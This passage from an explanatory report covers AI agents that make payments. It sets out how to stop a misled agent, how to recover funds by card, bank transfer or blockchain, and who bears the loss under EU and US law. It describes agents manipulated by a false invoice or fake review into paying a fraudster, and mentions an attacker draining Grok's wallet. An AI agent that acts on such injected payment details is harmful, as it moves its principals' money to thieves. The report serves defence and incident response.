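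There is little data on how often people wrongly approve an agent's payments. The MiniScope study of permission prompts used simulated users. In the Progent tests, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but a researcher checking policies for an experiment has more reason to concentrate than an employee approving the fortieth invoice of the day.

A company can measure how often its approvers miss errors by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with a wrong account number. It needs a fair number of tests, because even a careless approver can catch several in a row.

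Approval prompts are most useful when the person has information that the software lacks. An office manager knows whether the cleaners came after a flood, and a clerk can phone a supplier to check its new bank details. Software can block a second payment of the same invoice without asking anyone. Some shoppers may prefer a spending limit to repeated approval requests. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart planned to offer both in November 2026, letting customers require approval for an agent's purchases or set a spending limit.

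### Stopping a misled agent

Suppose the cleaning firm phones to ask why it hasn't been paid, and the company finds an account number in the record that nobody recognizes. Queued payments and other agents can carry on even after the company tells the agent to stop. The company should therefore respond in roughly this order, with several people working at once if possible.

1. **Freeze the releaser.** A single switch makes `release_payment` refuse every payment from the agent. This works before anyone knows which credential or document caused the problem.
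2. **Call the bank.** The bank may still be able to hold a transfer or alert the receiving bank. Under the agreed EU text, providers must accept reports of unauthorized use at all times and then block the payment instrument.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** The company cancels the agent's tokens, API keys and virtual cards. Some APIs check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. With a ten-minute token, that gap is small. An allowance on a blockchain lasts until a new transaction cancels it.
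4. **Cancel queued payments.** In the EU, a payer can withdraw consent until a payment becomes irrevocable. The payer can also withdraw consent to a whole series, and any later payment in it then counts as unauthorized.
5. **Trace delegated agents.** The agent may have passed tokens or budgets to other agents. The OAuth standard for token exchange leaves it to each system whether cancelling the first token also cancels those issued in exchange for it. The company therefore needs a record of every handover. Macaroons are simpler, because the server can refuse the original's identifier and every narrower copy stops working.
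6. **Repair the records.** Somebody restores the old account number, lists every payment made since it changed, and removes the false number from the agent's stored notes. The company keeps copies of the invoice, the tool calls and the approvals before it deletes anything.

The agent should restart with new credentials and without the permission that allowed the loss. If it can still edit supplier records, another false invoice can cause the same loss.

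### Getting the money back

| Payment | Before the money moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The issuer can block the card, or the merchant can cancel the order | The customer disputes the charge, and the issuer may reclaim it from the merchant |
| Bank transfer | The bank may stop a queued transfer, but has almost no time with an instant one | The bank requests a return, which depends on the money still being there and often on the recipient's consent |
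| Blockchain | The owner can withhold a transaction that the wallet has not sent | The recipient returns it voluntarily, or an exchange or stablecoin issuer freezes it |

Cards offer the best chance of recovering money, which is a good reason to use them for shopping agents. But a chargeback takes money from the merchant, who may have done nothing wrong. If a false review on another website led the agent to order the wrong shoes from an honest shop, returning the shoes is fairer than a chargeback.

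After a fraudulent bank transfer, the company has to try to recover the money before the thief moves it. On a blockchain, recovery often depends on the recipient, and most of the money from Grok's wallet came back only because the attacker returned it. In both cases, it helps to limit how much money the agent can access. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes the security executive Aaron Painter, who recommends a separate account with a limited balance. If the supplier company put €5,000 in such an account, the other €75,000 would be safe even if every cap failed.

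### Who bears the loss

The answer depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorized:

| What happened | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen credential | The bank usually refunds it, and the payer may bear up to €50 | Consumers have limited liability; for a business, it depends largely on the bank's security procedure |
| The owner approved a false payment | The payer usually bears the loss | The payer usually bears the loss |
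| A misled agent used authority the owner had given it | Unsettled | Often the payer, but unsettled |

In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, but a grossly negligent payer can lose the entire amount. If the payer denies having authorized a payment, the bank has to prove otherwise, and showing that the payment was correctly authenticated may not be enough. These protections can be weaker for business customers, because the current directive lets them agree with their bank to drop several of them, including the usual €50 limit on the payer's liability.

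The new regulation adds a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. This wouldn't help the supplier company, which is not a consumer and received a message in its cleaner's name. Two other additions might help the company. The bank would have to refund a transfer that went wrong because the bank failed to carry out the name check. It would also have to refund the payer if it couldn't show that both banks had monitored the payment for fraud.

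If an agent is misled, the dispute would depend on a new sentence in the regulation, under which a payment is not authorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. The company could argue that the fraudster modified the payment by supplying the account number. The bank could reply that the company's agent initiated it with the company's permission. The company's argument seems stronger if the agent broke a limit that the bank had agreed to enforce, and weaker if the company had let the agent edit supplier records freely.

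A company can therefore lose its refund by approving a payment, because an owner who taps "approve" on a fraudster's account number gives the bank good evidence of consent. Banks have a reason to ask for this approval. Under the agreed text, a payer who has not acted fraudulently bears no loss from an unauthorized payment if the bank skipped strong authentication, even if an exemption allowed it to.

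In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts but not business accounts. It limits a customer's losses to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or code within two business days. But it generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means to access the account. This exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission, so a customer who revokes an agent's access should notify the bank as well as the agent's provider. It is unsettled how the exception applies to software that a fraudster has manipulated.

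For transfers from business accounts, most states follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the company may have to bear the loss even if it never authorized the order. If the company's own agent sent the payment with a valid token, the company would usually have a weak case for recovering the money from the bank.

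When a card purchase by an AI agent is disputed, the merchant may bear the loss if the issuer accepts the dispute, and the customer bears it if the issuer treats the purchase as authorized. This can reconcile two reports that seem to conflict. Painter told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible once they have authorized an AI to act, while Cross writes that card network rules make the merchant liable by default for disputed agent purchases. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect AI purchases.

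New US legislation may clarify how to prove a user's authorization before it settles who pays. According to Fortune, Senator Warner's bill covers agents whose authority is limited and revocable. It would have NIST, the US standards institute, identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

Insurance could avoid part of the dispute over consent. Hua and colleagues propose a scheme in which an operator registers a promise in advance to keep to a cap or allowlist, and software checks the agent's payments against it. Changing the cap requires registering a new promise. However, a false invoice for €1,400 would still pass if the amount were under the cap and the receiving account were on the allowlist.
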